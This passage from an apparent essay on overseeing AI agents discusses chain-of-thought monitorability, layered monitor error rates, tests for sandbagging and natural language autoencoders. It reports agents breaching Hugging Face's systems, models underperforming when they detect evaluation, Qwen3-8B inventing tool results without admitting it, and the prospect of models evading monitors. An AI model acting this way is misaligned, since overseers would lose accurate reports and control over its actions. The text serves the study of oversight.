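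Li, Ma and colleagues therefore argue that evidence of faithfulness cannot substitute for evidence of monitorability, or vice versa. In their security study, they first looked for signs that the model's stated reasoning was connected to its answers. Removing a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a vulnerability changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in between 5 and 11. This is modest evidence that the stated step helped produce the answers.

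The jury still judged the analyses badly. It had to label each one correct, partly correct or incorrect. For DeepSeek-14B, it chose the right label 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. The task was not impossible, since human reviewers with the same materials agreed with one another much more than the jury agreed with them. The paper acknowledges that newer models may well do better.

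Their second study, a hint experiment, shows how a monitor can succeed without help from the chain. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly judged whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 test cases, but so did a rule based only on the final answer. The monitor also had the right answers, which an overseer who doesn't know the subject would lack. A fair test of what the chain adds would withhold those answers and, as Tu and colleagues did, compare verdicts with and without the chain.

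Li, Ma and colleagues want every claim about oversight to specify which property it concerns, which text the monitor read and which links between the model and the verdict the researchers tested. In their example, a university audits a tutoring assistant. The second study's evidence would support using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the chain as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

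### Trusting the monitor

People now read only a small part of what agents write. METR notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use models as monitors. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, cites a researcher who thinks agents do too much for people to monitor realistically without more AI. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which simple classifiers check a model's internal activity, a second model reviews the first model's actions, and further automated stages investigate before people respond. An overseer at the end of this process mostly depends on one model's account of another.

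The layers are necessary because serious misconduct is rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves misconduct, and a monitor catches 85% of those runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million runs, it will flag 850 bad ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags will be right. If a second reviewer checks the flagged runs with the same error rates, and its errors are independent, 723 of the bad runs and about 100 of the harmless ones will still be flagged. Then 88% of the flags will be right, but the two stages together will have missed 277 bad runs. If the reviewers shared blind spots, more false alarms would get through, because the second would repeat some of the first one's mistakes.

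As with a human expert, an overseer can judge a monitor by its track record if someone has tested it on cases where the truth is known. Such cases are easier to create for misconduct than for specialist answers. A researcher who tells an agent to sabotage a program knows which runs contain sabotage, and Yan and Hewitt needed only a word count to label violations of the word limit. It is useful to know what share of bad runs the monitor catches and what share of harmless runs it flags, on work like the overseer's own.

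These tests cover only the misconduct somebody thought of. OpenAI supplements recorded incidents and simulated attacks with audits of its current internal traffic. An audit can find misconduct the monitor missed, but only if it includes runs the monitor did not flag and if the auditor can recognise the problem.

A real incident offers some support for monitoring. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's report that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. But OpenAI was judging its own system, and already knew what had happened. Its claim also doesn't establish how often the system would have raised false alarms.

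Korbak and colleagues warn that all such evidence may weaken if future models learn to avoid detection. Even for today's models, the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, according to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

Monitors are harder to test once they are better than people at the task. Researchers often score a monitor by how well it agrees with human reviewers, but a disagreement may then mean that the reviewers are wrong. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest checking monitors against facts that do not depend on anyone's judgement. For example, if a monitor reports an exploitable flaw, someone can try the attack in a safe environment.

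Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes an assistant that turns questions about a model into programs that a person can run. To find out whether a model deliberately does worse when it knows that someone is testing it, the program would:

1. generate 20 tasks of a chosen kind;
2. have the model do each task twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without;
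3. have another model rate the skill of each response from 0 to 10;
4. report a problem if the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

The overseer can then rely on the result of the experiment instead of the assistant's word. Someone still has to confirm that the program tests the right thing, as with a formal proof in Lean. Here they must also trust the model that rates the responses, which could be a weak point if the tasks are in quantum chemistry. The proposal was a research plan rather than a finished tool when Steinhardt published it in July.

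### Translating internal activity into text

Monitors can also examine a model's internal activity instead of its writing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team is giving this more attention partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Translating internal activity into text is becoming practical, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on it. But Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* similarly concludes that newer oversight methods in general are not yet mature enough to make up for the likely decline of existing ones.

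One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. At each point in a text, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called an activation. The method uses two modified copies of the model:

1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it in English.
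2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers.
3. Training rewards the pair for coming close.

Researchers measure success by the share of the variation in the numbers that survives the round trip:

share recovered = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error from always guessing the average activation).

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the share is 70%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports shares of about 60% to 80% for three Claude models.

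They object that a description can pass this test without being true. Someone looking for "the woman with the violin case" may find the right passenger even if the case contains a laptop. Similarly, a description may identify an activation while misdescribing what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related method whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. The researcher, Chalnev, took this mainly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves say that their training does not explicitly reward faithfulness.

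A translator may also add knowledge of its own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3, the better method answered 64% correctly from the activations, but the same model also answered 64% correctly from the original text alone. The method's accuracy therefore did not show that it had revealed anything about the model's internal state.

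More training alone does not solve these problems. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that under the usual method, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gained more unsupported details. A richer training signal limited their growth. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead reconstruct the source text from the activation and have a separate model answer questions about the reconstructed text, which a reader can inspect.

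*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested the tool on a small model, Qwen3-8B, using tasks closer to an overseer's needs. Briefly rewarding the translator for true claims and penalising it for false ones made its checkable claims more accurate, but doing this throughout training made its descriptions vague and evasive. None of the paper's improvements helped the tool detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The method also takes too much computation to apply to every token of a long transcript.

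So a translation is another explanation that somebody has to check. It can still be useful, because it comes from a different source than the chain and may point to something an overseer can verify independently. Šekrst and Geld recount that descriptions of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested it was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, though nothing in the prompt indicated this. Researchers followed the clue to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

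Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its internal activity at that point included phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to use this test to compare versions of the system that produces the descriptions. But an overseer who saw such a phrase could check the broken tool's log for any returned records without knowing anything about licensing. A description would help much less with the C program, because a model that sincerely believes its analysis has no hidden doubt for the description to reveal.
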